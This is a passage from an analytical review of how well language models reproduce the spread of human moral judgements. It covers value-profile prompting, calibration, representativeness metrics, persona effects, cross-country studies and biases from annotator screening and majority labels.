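The paper reports that the OpenAI models were the best single models, with a gap of 0.25. A panel that drew its answers at random from all the models did slightly better, with a gap of 0.22. Using personas did not help.

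The panel's gap of 0.25 is only slightly better than that of a forecast that contains no information. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at every level of consensus, from even splits to full agreement, so the average majority is about 75%. Someone who answered "50%" to every dilemma would therefore have a gap of about 0.25, and so would a model that always gave the majority's verdict.

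The average combines small gaps on clear cases with large gaps on contested ones. The models came close to the voters when at least 90% of voters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. Answering "50%" on those dilemmas would have given a gap of about 0.05. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, and according to the preprint that verdict was usually "acceptable".

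*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for 25 models on tests that ask what someone should do in a given situation. The gap was smallest where people agreed. In contested cases, the models recommended a narrower range of actions than people did. This narrower range persisted across different models, which may be why Russo and colleagues' panel helped so little.

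But these experiments sampled verdicts. Russo and colleagues told the model to act as "an impartial moral evaluator", not to predict what forum users would think, and none of their methods asked for percentages. Their results show that the models' own verdicts vary much less than people's, but not how well the same models could have predicted the vote. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that asking for percentages would have reduced the gap.

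### The values in the rationales

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a language model called Value Kaleidoscope to extract the values mentioned in each rationale, which produced 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They grouped these by similarity, had GPT-4o mini tidy the groups, and asked five research assistants to revise the result. Four arrived at the same list of 60 values.

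People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty. But the models relied more heavily on their top ten, which made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity, convenience and communication, among other values, relatively more often than the models did.

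Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because thousands of people wrote the human rationales, while the model rationales came from about ten models that answered the same prompt repeatedly. The difference was smaller within a single dilemma, where the entropy of the values averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models (1 means all values are equally common). The gap was widest on contested dilemmas.

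Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new verdicts and rationales from people and models on 500 moral judgements. The models often agreed with the majority label, but even when they did, they weighed considerations such as harm, promises, justice and the relevance of an excuse differently from people. This seems a good reason not to assume that a model that matches the majority will also predict how people divide on a new case, where those considerations may favour different verdicts.

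### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If models rely on too few values, one could tell them which values to consider. Russo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, does this in five steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in all the human rationales. These overall frequencies are called *G₀*.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, create a distribution of values *G_t* from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α*G₀*. The number α controls how far a topic can depart from the overall frequencies.
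3. For a dilemma with 32 human votes, draw 32 value profiles from its topic's distribution. One profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and privacy 0.2.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.
5. Count the 32 verdicts.

With α = 10, autonomy's share in a topic averages 5.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With α = 50, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

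The method reduced the average gap from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3% (63.6% from the rounded figures). On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The share taken up by the models' ten most-used values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement, which Russo and colleagues take as evidence that specific values are needed.

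The profiles contain no verdicts, so the method does not simply leak the answer. But the rationales behind the profiles and the choice of α both came from the test dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. That is still a large improvement, and it is the better estimate of what a new user could expect.

It is hard to tell why the method works, because the results depend heavily on α. The gap was 18.2 points with α = 1, 8.0 with α = 10 and 14.2 with α = 50. If each topic's distribution were updated with the values counted in that topic, as is usual, α should hardly matter, since there are tens of thousands of rationales. The profiles may therefore reflect random variation around the overall frequencies more than the topic.

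The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is also surprisingly small. If a model drew 32 verdicts at exactly the human rate on an evenly split dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points. Pooling verdicts from several runs could explain the lower figure. Until someone repeats the experiment, it seems safer to conclude only that varied value profiles make verdicts more varied, without assuming that the verdicts match the human split on each dilemma.

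Russo and colleagues also combined several profiles into one answer that presents a range of views. A hundred people each compared five such answers with ordinary ones. They rated the combined answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a simple binomial test on 258 out of 500 choices gives a p-value of about 0.5, so there is no real evidence that people liked the combined answers better.

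### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Someone with a few human answers can also correct the model's output without changing the prompt. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) does this with a regression. For a question about trust in doctors and nurses, suppose the model predicts shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for the four answers, while the survey found 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. This gives four training pairs, the first being 0.6 and 0.25. The regression learns from many such pairs which human share typically corresponds to a given predicted share. It then converts each share in a new prediction separately and rescales the results to add up to 1.

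The study tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, including the World Values Survey. The table shows average scores for five of the models when the prompt did not mention a demographic group. The score is based on Wasserstein distance, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | All surveys, before | All surveys, after | World Values Survey, before | World Values Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
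| Repeated sampling | 64.0 | 84.6 | 54.3 | 81.1 |
| Sampling with reworded prompts | 64.1 | 84.6 | 54.4 | 80.6 |
| Verbalized distribution | 80.1 | 85.1 | 74.6 | 81.1 |

Across all models and methods, the correction improved the score in about 95% of set-ups, by an average of 16.3 points. Most of that gain came from correcting the results of repeated sampling. For someone who asks the model for percentages, the gain is likely to be closer to five points. Human answers to between one and ten questions were usually enough for the correction. It did not help every group. On a survey about science and health, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

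The method can make extreme predictions less extreme, much as temperature scaling does, but it can't fix a prediction that ranks the answers wrongly. In the example, the model gave 0.2 to two answers whose true shares were 0.5 and 0.1. A regression whose only input is the predicted share has to return the same value for both.

On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen corrected scores behind the table's last column are exactly 80.3, although they come from four different models and three methods of asking. The most likely explanation is that the regression learned to ignore the model and return the same share for every answer. If so, assuming equal shares would also score 80.3, without a language model. Kambhatla and colleagues do not include that baseline in their main results, but it would be essential in a test on moral questions.

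### Models released in 2026

Most of these results come from models that are one or two years old. There is some evidence about newer models, but it mainly concerns other kinds of questions.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had models simulate the participants in social science experiments. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distorted the distribution of answers more than Qwen3.6, a smaller and weaker model. They also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. In one study, each of the three had a pair of conditions in which its simulated participants showed no variation. Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour, had an error of 0.076 on the distributions, while the other models' errors ranged from 0.125 to 0.164.

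*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted people's average behaviour more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ. Better models have evidently not solved this problem, at least when researchers build the distribution from individual simulated answers.

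*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to moral judgement, because some of its 26 survey questions are about whether certain acts are justifiable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models for percentages as well as single answers. The models reproduced the overall distributions reasonably well. But when a prompt described a respondent, the models' percentages gave that person's actual answer less probability than a simple statistical baseline did. The baseline used only the usual answers of people with the same demographics. The larger models did no better at this.

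None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model's estimates of what percentage of people would condemn the behaviour in an everyday dilemma. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas would suit such a test if the prompt specified whose behaviour was being judged. The test should also compare the model's estimates with a forecast of 50% for every dilemma, because that forecast would have matched the best single models in the original experiment.

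## Testing whether the population is represented

A prediction can match the votes in the test data exactly and still be wrong about the public. If 62% of the annotators accept the brother's refusal to lend his car and the model predicts 62%, its score is perfect, but the annotators may not resemble the population. Even if they do, the model may be right about the overall percentage and wrong about the young, the religious or the poor. Unrepresentative samples and errors about particular groups need separate tests, because fixing one does not fix the other.

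### Weighting the sample

Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to group A, where 70% call the refusal acceptable, and 20% belong to group B, where 30% do. The vote share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If the population is half A and half B, the figure should be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%, so the apparent majority exists only because the sample has too many people from group A. *Post-stratification* corrects this by counting each group in proportion to its share of the population:

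$$\hat{p}(y) = \sum_g W_g\, s_g(y)$$

*W_g* is group *g*'s share of the population, and *s_g*(*y*) is the proportion of that group's annotators who chose *y*. This is equivalent to weighting each annotator from A by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each annotator from B by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few people now have a large weight. With 100 annotators, the 20 from group B determine half of the result. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a sample with 50 people from each group. A balanced sample of only 64 people would be about as precise.

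Post-stratification also requires a record of each annotator's group and reliable figures for the size of each group in the population. Pollsters usually have both, but forum votes usually come with no record of who cast them, so nobody can reweight them to match a country's adults.

### What weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot represent a group that has no respondents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses the European Social Survey, which covers people aged 15 and over in private households and so excludes prisoners and nursing home residents. Suppose an unsampled group makes up 10% of the population, and A and B make up 45% each. A and B then contribute 45 percentage points to the total, and the unsampled group could add anywhere from 0 to 10, so the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 55%.

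Weights also fail when respondents and non-respondents in the same group hold different views. Suppose half of group B never goes online, and 60% of that half would accept the refusal. The online half, which supplied all of the group's annotators, still accepts it at 30%. The true share is then 45% for B and 57.5% for the population, but post-stratification gives 50%. Recruiting more annotators from the same website would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

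Researchers can reduce this error by weighting on more characteristics, such as education as well as age and sex. But each added characteristic divides the sample into smaller groups, and some reasons for not answering are not recorded in a census. Weighting also cannot restore minority votes that were discarded when the answers were reduced to majority labels.

### A correct total from incorrect groups

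The same formula can combine a model's predictions for each group. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of group A and 10% of group B would accept the refusal. With equal weights the total is 50%, which is correct, even though the prediction for each group is off by 20 points. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) treats a correct demographic mix as necessary but not sufficient, because the answers within each combination of sex, age and region may still be wrong.

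*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that adding demographic details to a prompt did not consistently improve overall agreement with real respondents, but could shift errors from one group to another. These shifts were most erratic in small groups. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups.

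Small groups are harder to test, though. If a survey has only 30 respondents from a group that splits evenly, even a prediction that matches the group's true split would differ from the survey result by about 7 points on average. So a larger error for a small group doesn't prove that the model understands it less well. The comparison should include the error of a random resample of the group's real respondents, as Suh and colleagues' did.

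### The representativeness formula

The best-known test of this kind comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question they compared a model's answer probabilities with the weighted answers of the survey's respondents. Their measure of alignment is

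$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1}\right)$$

where *Q* is the set of questions, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two distributions, *W* is their Wasserstein distance and *N* is the number of answers to the question. On a four-point scale the largest possible distance is 3, so a distance of 0.4 gives a score of 0.87, and a perfect match gives 1. *Representativeness* is the score when *D*₁ comes from the model without any description of a respondent. *D*₂ can be the whole population or a single group.

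For the car story, with equal groups A and B, a model that predicts 50% scores 1.0 for the population but only 0.8 for each group. A model that predicts 60% scores 0.9 for the population, 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. No single prediction can score 1.0 for both groups because they disagree, so a low score for one group is not always a defect in the model. However, a large difference between two groups' scores shows which group's views the default answer more closely resembles.

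Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now several generations old. The table compares davinci, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which it also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

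The later model, text-davinci-003, scored lower for every group, but its score fell about twice as much for very conservative people (0.111) as for very liberal ones (0.057). An overall score would show the decline but not which group's score fell most. Much of the decline came from overconfidence, since the model typically gave one answer a probability above 99%.

The scores sound better than they are. A much smaller model, ada, beat davinci in all four rows. In Suh and colleagues' test on Pew questions, giving every answer an equal share would have scored roughly 0.82 on this scale, so a model can apparently reach 0.8 by spreading its probability widely, without any information about Americans. Santurkar and colleagues offer a more demanding comparison, in which all 60 groups were closer to the general population than any of the models was.

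They also told the models which group to imitate, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models improved, but by similar amounts for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained. Even this result overstates how well the models would predict unknown answers. The score for each question uses whichever of three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, and nobody can choose a prompt that way without already knowing those answers.

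### Differences between countries

Country comparisons raise the same question on a larger scale. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 13 moral questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the surveys' original languages. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted each language by its share of the completed questionnaires.

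The model's answers matched national averages best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They understated the differences between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries and the rest of the world, while differences within each group were about the same as in the real averages or slightly larger.

The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar offences almost everywhere, and more harshly than people do. Its answers on abortion, divorce, euthanasia, homosexuality and casual sex clustered around the averages of WEIRD countries. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers, which are uniformly disapproving. On abortion and the related topics, Vicario and colleagues first write that the model was stricter than people outside WEIRD countries, but later imply that it was more permissive, which fits the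 clustering better.

The experiment's design explains some of the lost variation. The prompts contained the survey question in a given language but did not name a country, so the model could not distinguish Mexico from Colombia. English answers make up 86% of the model's score for Kenya and all of its score for Britain, so the two scores were almost certain to be similar. The experiment is good evidence that a user's language is a poor substitute for the user's country, but weaker evidence about how well the model can describe Kenyan opinion, because no prompt mentioned Kenya.

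*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared AI estimates of moral views in particular nations with answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the full study. Versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each country would rate statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

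Two further checks gave similar results. One used local languages and new data from 4,666 people in nine countries, and the other used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Zewail and colleagues weighted the main survey by age and sex, but its respondents answered online and may be better educated or more globally connected than other people in their countries. People in some countries may also agree more readily with any statement, which could explain part of the gap, because a model that predicted their moral concern correctly would still underestimate their ratings.

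Not every study finds a Western advantage. Jin and colleagues translated the Moral Machine's dilemmas into 107 languages and found that most models did not do significantly worse in languages with fewer speakers. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.45, Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human preferences was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Judgements about whom to save in a car accident may depend less on local culture than judgements about abortion do.

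Models also differ so much that results from one cannot be assumed to hold for others. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations with Pew's national averages on moral issues of 0.57 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and −0.60 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

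Wightman and colleagues examined differences within countries as well as between them. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions about values and opinions, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Only a few questions are clearly moral, such as whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt children as straight couples. Others concern trust, climate change or the European Union.

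They asked each question 20 times and kept the model's most common answer. The score for one person and one question is

$$1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of possible answers. Averaged over all people and questions, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. The differences between groups were smaller. The last column of this table converts them into steps on an eleven-point scale.

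| Comparison | Difference in score | Steps out of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| Most and least comfortable on their income | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

The first group in each row was closer to the models. People with more education also scored higher. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar tilt towards educated and wealthy Americans in OpenAI's models three years earlier, so the tilt evidently persists in newer models.

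Wightman and colleagues then tested whether countries differ only because their residents have different demographic traits. They reweighted each country's respondents to have roughly the same mix of incomes, religions and other traits as the whole sample, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. This suggests that reweighting Swedish answers to match Bulgaria's demographics would not reproduce Bulgarian opinion. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individuals' scores, and country combined with 15 demographic traits explained 28% to 43%.

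The score is less useful for studying disagreement because it compares each person with a single answer. If half of a group answers 0 and the other half answers 10 on an eleven-point scale, every possible model answer gives the group an average score of 0.55, whereas a unanimous group can score 1. A low score may therefore reflect division within the group rather than the model's failure to represent it.

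Moderate answers can also raise the score because they are never far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest overall scores, tended to answer near the middle. Wightman and colleagues examined how extreme people's answers were and concluded that extremity did not explain their main findings about groups, though it may explain part of the pattern for these two models.

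### Personas that exaggerate and flatten

If a model's default answer suits some groups better than others, one remedy is to tell it which group to represent, but this can make differences between groups too large and differences within them too small. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 70% of A and 30% of B judge an act acceptable. A model asked a hundred times as a member of each group might always answer "acceptable" for A and "unacceptable" for B. The gap between the groups would then grow from 40 points to 100, and all disagreement within them would disappear. A test that checks only the overall average would miss both errors, because the average would still be 50%.

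*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) reports the exaggeration on moral dilemmas. The researchers gave three models 10,000 accident scenarios and 14 personas in opposing pairs, such as old and young or conservative and progressive. For each persona they estimated nine preferences, as Awad and colleagues had done for real players. They measured the distance between two personas as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine preferences.

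Conservative and progressive players of the real game made similar choices, but the distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was 0.48. The distance would be the same if the personas differed by 48 percentage points on one of the nine preferences and matched on the other eight. Much of the difference concerned social status, with the conservative persona favouring people of high status and the progressive persona favouring people of low status. Real players in every group leaned towards saving people of higher status, so the model seems to have applied a political stereotype.

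Personas worsened the match in some cases, but with 13 of the 14 personas, GPT-3.5 was closer to the corresponding group of players than GPT-3.5 without a persona was to players in general. Kim and colleagues' results therefore support testing each persona against its group rather than avoiding personas altogether.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied both errors with 3,200 participants and four chat models from 2023. It covered 16 American identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The study compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers to see which they resembled.

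The models' answers about life with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this happens because text rarely reveals its author's identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often appears in text that other people wrote about blind people. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, and that task is closer to moral annotation than writing about one's life is.

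The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible categories. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training losses such as cross-entropy, which they say reward the more likely answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because expected cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true distribution of answers. Chat training is a more likely cause, since pretrained models match survey answers better than their chat versions do. All four models had some form of chat training, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

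A distinctive name, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature helped less. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Adding detail to personas does not reliably solve the problem either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla et al., 2026) found that a model's internal representations of different personas became more alike as the descriptions grew richer. It also tested whether pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life disagree in the simulation. On the Moral Machine, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was about −0.30 for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, so pairs that disagreed more in real life tended to disagree less in the simulation.

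*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated answers with real ones from a Korean opinion survey. On one environmental question, 68% of real respondents chose a particular answer, compared with 90% of detailed personas, 95% of personas with only demographic traits, and 100% of answers generated without a persona. Detail helped on that question, but the average error across all groups and questions was still 29 percentage points. On the most divisive question, the personas ranked pairs of groups correctly in only 10 of 22 comparisons, no better than chance.

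### Choosing the reference population

All of these tests need a decision about who counts, and researchers have made it in different ways.

| Study | People | Weights | Human figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | American adults | Pew's survey weights | Full distribution |
| Vicario and colleagues | Residents of each country | Languages, by share of questionnaires | National average |
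| Zewail and colleagues | Online respondents in 48 countries | Age and sex | National average |
| Wightman and colleagues | Residents of 30 countries | Demographics within countries, but not population size | Each person's answer |
| Jin and colleagues | Moral Machine players | Languages, by number of speakers | Average preferences |
| Kim and colleagues | Moral Machine players | For East and West, countries by number of responses | Average preferences |

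Only OpinionQA tests whether a model reproduces how opinion divides within a group. A model could pass the other tests without reproducing any of the disagreement among Nigerians, for example.

The choice of weights can matter more than any error in the model. In Pew's 2025 survey, 5% of Swedes and 93% of Indonesians called homosexuality morally unacceptable. The combined figure is 49% if the two countries count equally, but about 90% if every person counts equally, because Indonesia has roughly 27 times as many people. Wightman and colleagues left out weights for population size so that large countries would not dominate their results. That is sensible for comparing countries, but the resulting average does not describe Europeans as a whole.

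Developers face a similar choice about accuracy by group, which statistics can inform but not settle. Suppose a population is 80% group A and 20% group B, with acceptance rates of 70% and 30%. A developer who wants the smallest average error per person, measured against the acceptance rate of that person's group, should predict 70% for everyone. The average error is then 8 points, all of it from the 40-point error for group B. Predicting the population's true acceptance rate of 62% raises the average error to 12.8 points. A developer who wants the smallest error for the worst-served group should predict 50%, which is off by 20 points for both groups.

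A single default distribution is hard to defend for a product with users around the world. The 49% figure describes both Sweden and Indonesia poorly, and the 90% figure also describes Sweden poorly. If a user asks what people think, the product can give separate figures for named countries, with the date of each survey. It should not guess the country from the language, since a question in Spanish could come from Spain or Mexico.

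A content moderation system has less freedom, because it may have to apply one threshold to everyone who sees a comment. Its developers then have to decide whether the relevant population is the platform's users, the residents of the countries where it operates, or the people the comments are about. These groups can differ widely, and a survey of users will miss anyone who left because of the comments. In practice, whoever picks the dataset often makes this decision, sometimes by using the survey that was easiest to obtain. Publishing the choice of population, the weights and each group's score would at least let people who were left out object.

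## How majority and annotator bias enter the model

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can yield a model that leaves out some of their views. A view can be lost after recruitment through any of the decisions about which workers to admit, what to ask them, how many items each one labels, how to combine the answers and how to score the predictions.

### Screening for reliable workers

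Online workers can earn more per hour by clicking without reading, so dataset builders try to screen out careless ones. For the Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues vetted workers with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that scores annotators by comparing their answers.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for questions with a right answer. MACE assumes that every item has one true label. An annotator either tries, and then always gives the true label, or is "spamming", and then picks an answer out of habit without regard to the item. If the true label is *t*, the probability that annotator *j* answers *y* is

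$$P_j(y \mid t) = \theta_j\,[y = t] + (1 - \theta_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

where [*y* = *t*] is 1 if the answer is the true label and 0 otherwise, and *ξ_j*(*y*) is how often this annotator gives the answer *y* when spamming. The trust score *θ_j* is the probability that the annotator is trying. MACE has no access to the true labels, so it estimates them from the current trust scores, re-estimates the scores from those labels, and repeats. It does this from many random starting points and keeps the solution that makes the observed answers most probable.

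On three language tasks with known answers, the best version's scores had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the simple rate of agreement with other annotators.

Moral questions may have no single true label for MACE to find. Suppose three workers from one camp and two from another judge which of two actions is worse. Workers in the same camp always agree, the two camps always disagree, and each answer is equally common over the whole set. If MACE treats the three as reliable and the two as guessing, the five answers to an item have a probability of ½ × (½)² = 1/8. If it treats the two as reliable and the three as guessing, the probability is ½ × (½)³ = 1/16. The first solution fits better, so the three get a trust score of 1 and the two get 0, even though both camps were equally consistent.

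Milder dissent also lowers a worker's score. A thoughtful worker who rejects the consensus on one pair in five would score about 0.6, the same as someone who follows the consensus on 60% of pairs and flips a coin for the rest.

The workers who passed the screening for the Dilemmas may therefore have been careful, conventional or both. The resulting bias is probably limited, because Lourie and colleagues paired actions at random and many of the pairs must have had an obvious answer. Disagreement is a fairly good sign of carelessness on those pairs, though not on contested ones.

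*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested MACE and two other agreement-based filters on two datasets whose organisers had already identified the spammers by other means. One contains safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is an opinion survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. Neither is about moral judgement. On the safety ratings, MACE told spammers from genuine annotators most accurately when it removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. As the filters removed more people, the average rating moved further from that of the genuine annotators, and the variety of answers usually shrank.

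The filters failed partly because they are designed to catch random answering, whereas most of the spammers answered much like everyone else and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer can agree with others often enough to pass, while an honest dissenter may be filtered out. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers alone.

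### Asking for a view or for the application of a rule

The wording of the task also affects how much annotators disagree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal view. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

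| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If annotators had split in the same proportion on every post, 73.9% agreement would correspond to a split of about 85 to 15, and 93.7% to about 97 to 3. A model trained on the second group's vote shares would predict near-consensus on posts where people's own opinions differ. The third group's result suggests that mentioning criteria isn't enough to change the answers. Without detailed guidelines, people seem to fall back on their own views.

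Röttger and colleagues consider both kinds of data useful, as long as the dataset builder chooses one deliberately. A platform enforcing its policy needs people to apply a rule. The guidelines are a problem for estimating a distribution of judgements, because twenty people who apply the same rule give something closer to one opinion than to twenty. The Anecdotes record forum users' own verdicts, while the trained students who annotated the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus applied a scheme from psychology. A 90% vote share in the corpus may therefore reflect the students' training more than wider agreement.

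### What annotators believe

When people do give their own view, their other beliefs affect it. The best evidence concerns offensive language rather than moral dilemmas. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. The higher someone scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive (correlation −0.51) and the less racist (−0.57) they found these five. The rater's race mattered less. Black participants gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave 3.59. A panel that matches the population on race could therefore still be unrepresentative in the beliefs that most affect its ratings.

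These beliefs can make a person stricter about some posts and more lenient about others. In a second study with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did, although in the first study they had rated the anti-Black posts as less racist.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used such differences to predict ratings. It trained a language model on posts that five people had each rated for offensiveness, from 0 to 4. The average error on an individual's rating was 0.88 when the model received only the text, and 0.69 when it also received the rater's demographics and answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem. The error in predicting the variance of a post's ratings fell from 1.16 to 0.78.

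Demographics alone reduced the individual error to 0.79, which seems to conflict with the finding in *Beyond Demographics* that demographics add little. The model may have partly learned to recognise individual annotators, since fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles, including the survey answers, belonged to more than one annotator. Giving the model an explicit identity number did not help, which is evidence against this explanation, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that language models make poor use of such numbers.

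### A few people who label most items

The annotations in large datasets of moral language often come from few people. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses three large datasets. One of them, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, has 61,226 annotations from six trained coders, or about 10,000 each. Another, made of news excerpts, has a similar number from 654 people, or about 112 each. The Reddit corpus can show very precisely what its six coders think, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

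Annotators within a team may also do unequal shares of the work, as they did for the Twitter corpus. Suppose three of 23 annotators supply 20% of the labels each and the other twenty supply 2% each. If the three call half of all actions wrong and the others call 30% wrong, 42% of the labels will be "wrong", although the average annotator gives that answer only 33% of the time. More labels from the same three would make this bias worse. For estimating how strict the population is, the team is only as informative as about eight equally active people (one divided by the sum of the squared shares).

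Limiting the number of items each person labels prevents prolific annotators from having too much influence. If the labels already exist, a researcher can give prolific annotators less weight per label, or model each annotator separately and weight everyone equally when combining the results. Neither method works if the dataset builder has discarded the record of who gave which label.

### Majority labels

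Suppose 60% of a population belongs to one group and 40% to another, and the groups disagree about every item. If each panel of annotators has the same split, the majority label is always the larger group's judgement, and the labels used to train a model contain no evidence that the smaller group exists.

Real panels are small, and sometimes the smaller group happens to have more members on one. More votes per item make this rarer:

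| Random annotators per item | Majority labels that side with the 60% group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The average vote share is 60% in every row. A team that buys more votes and then keeps only the majority label therefore removes the minority view more thoroughly.

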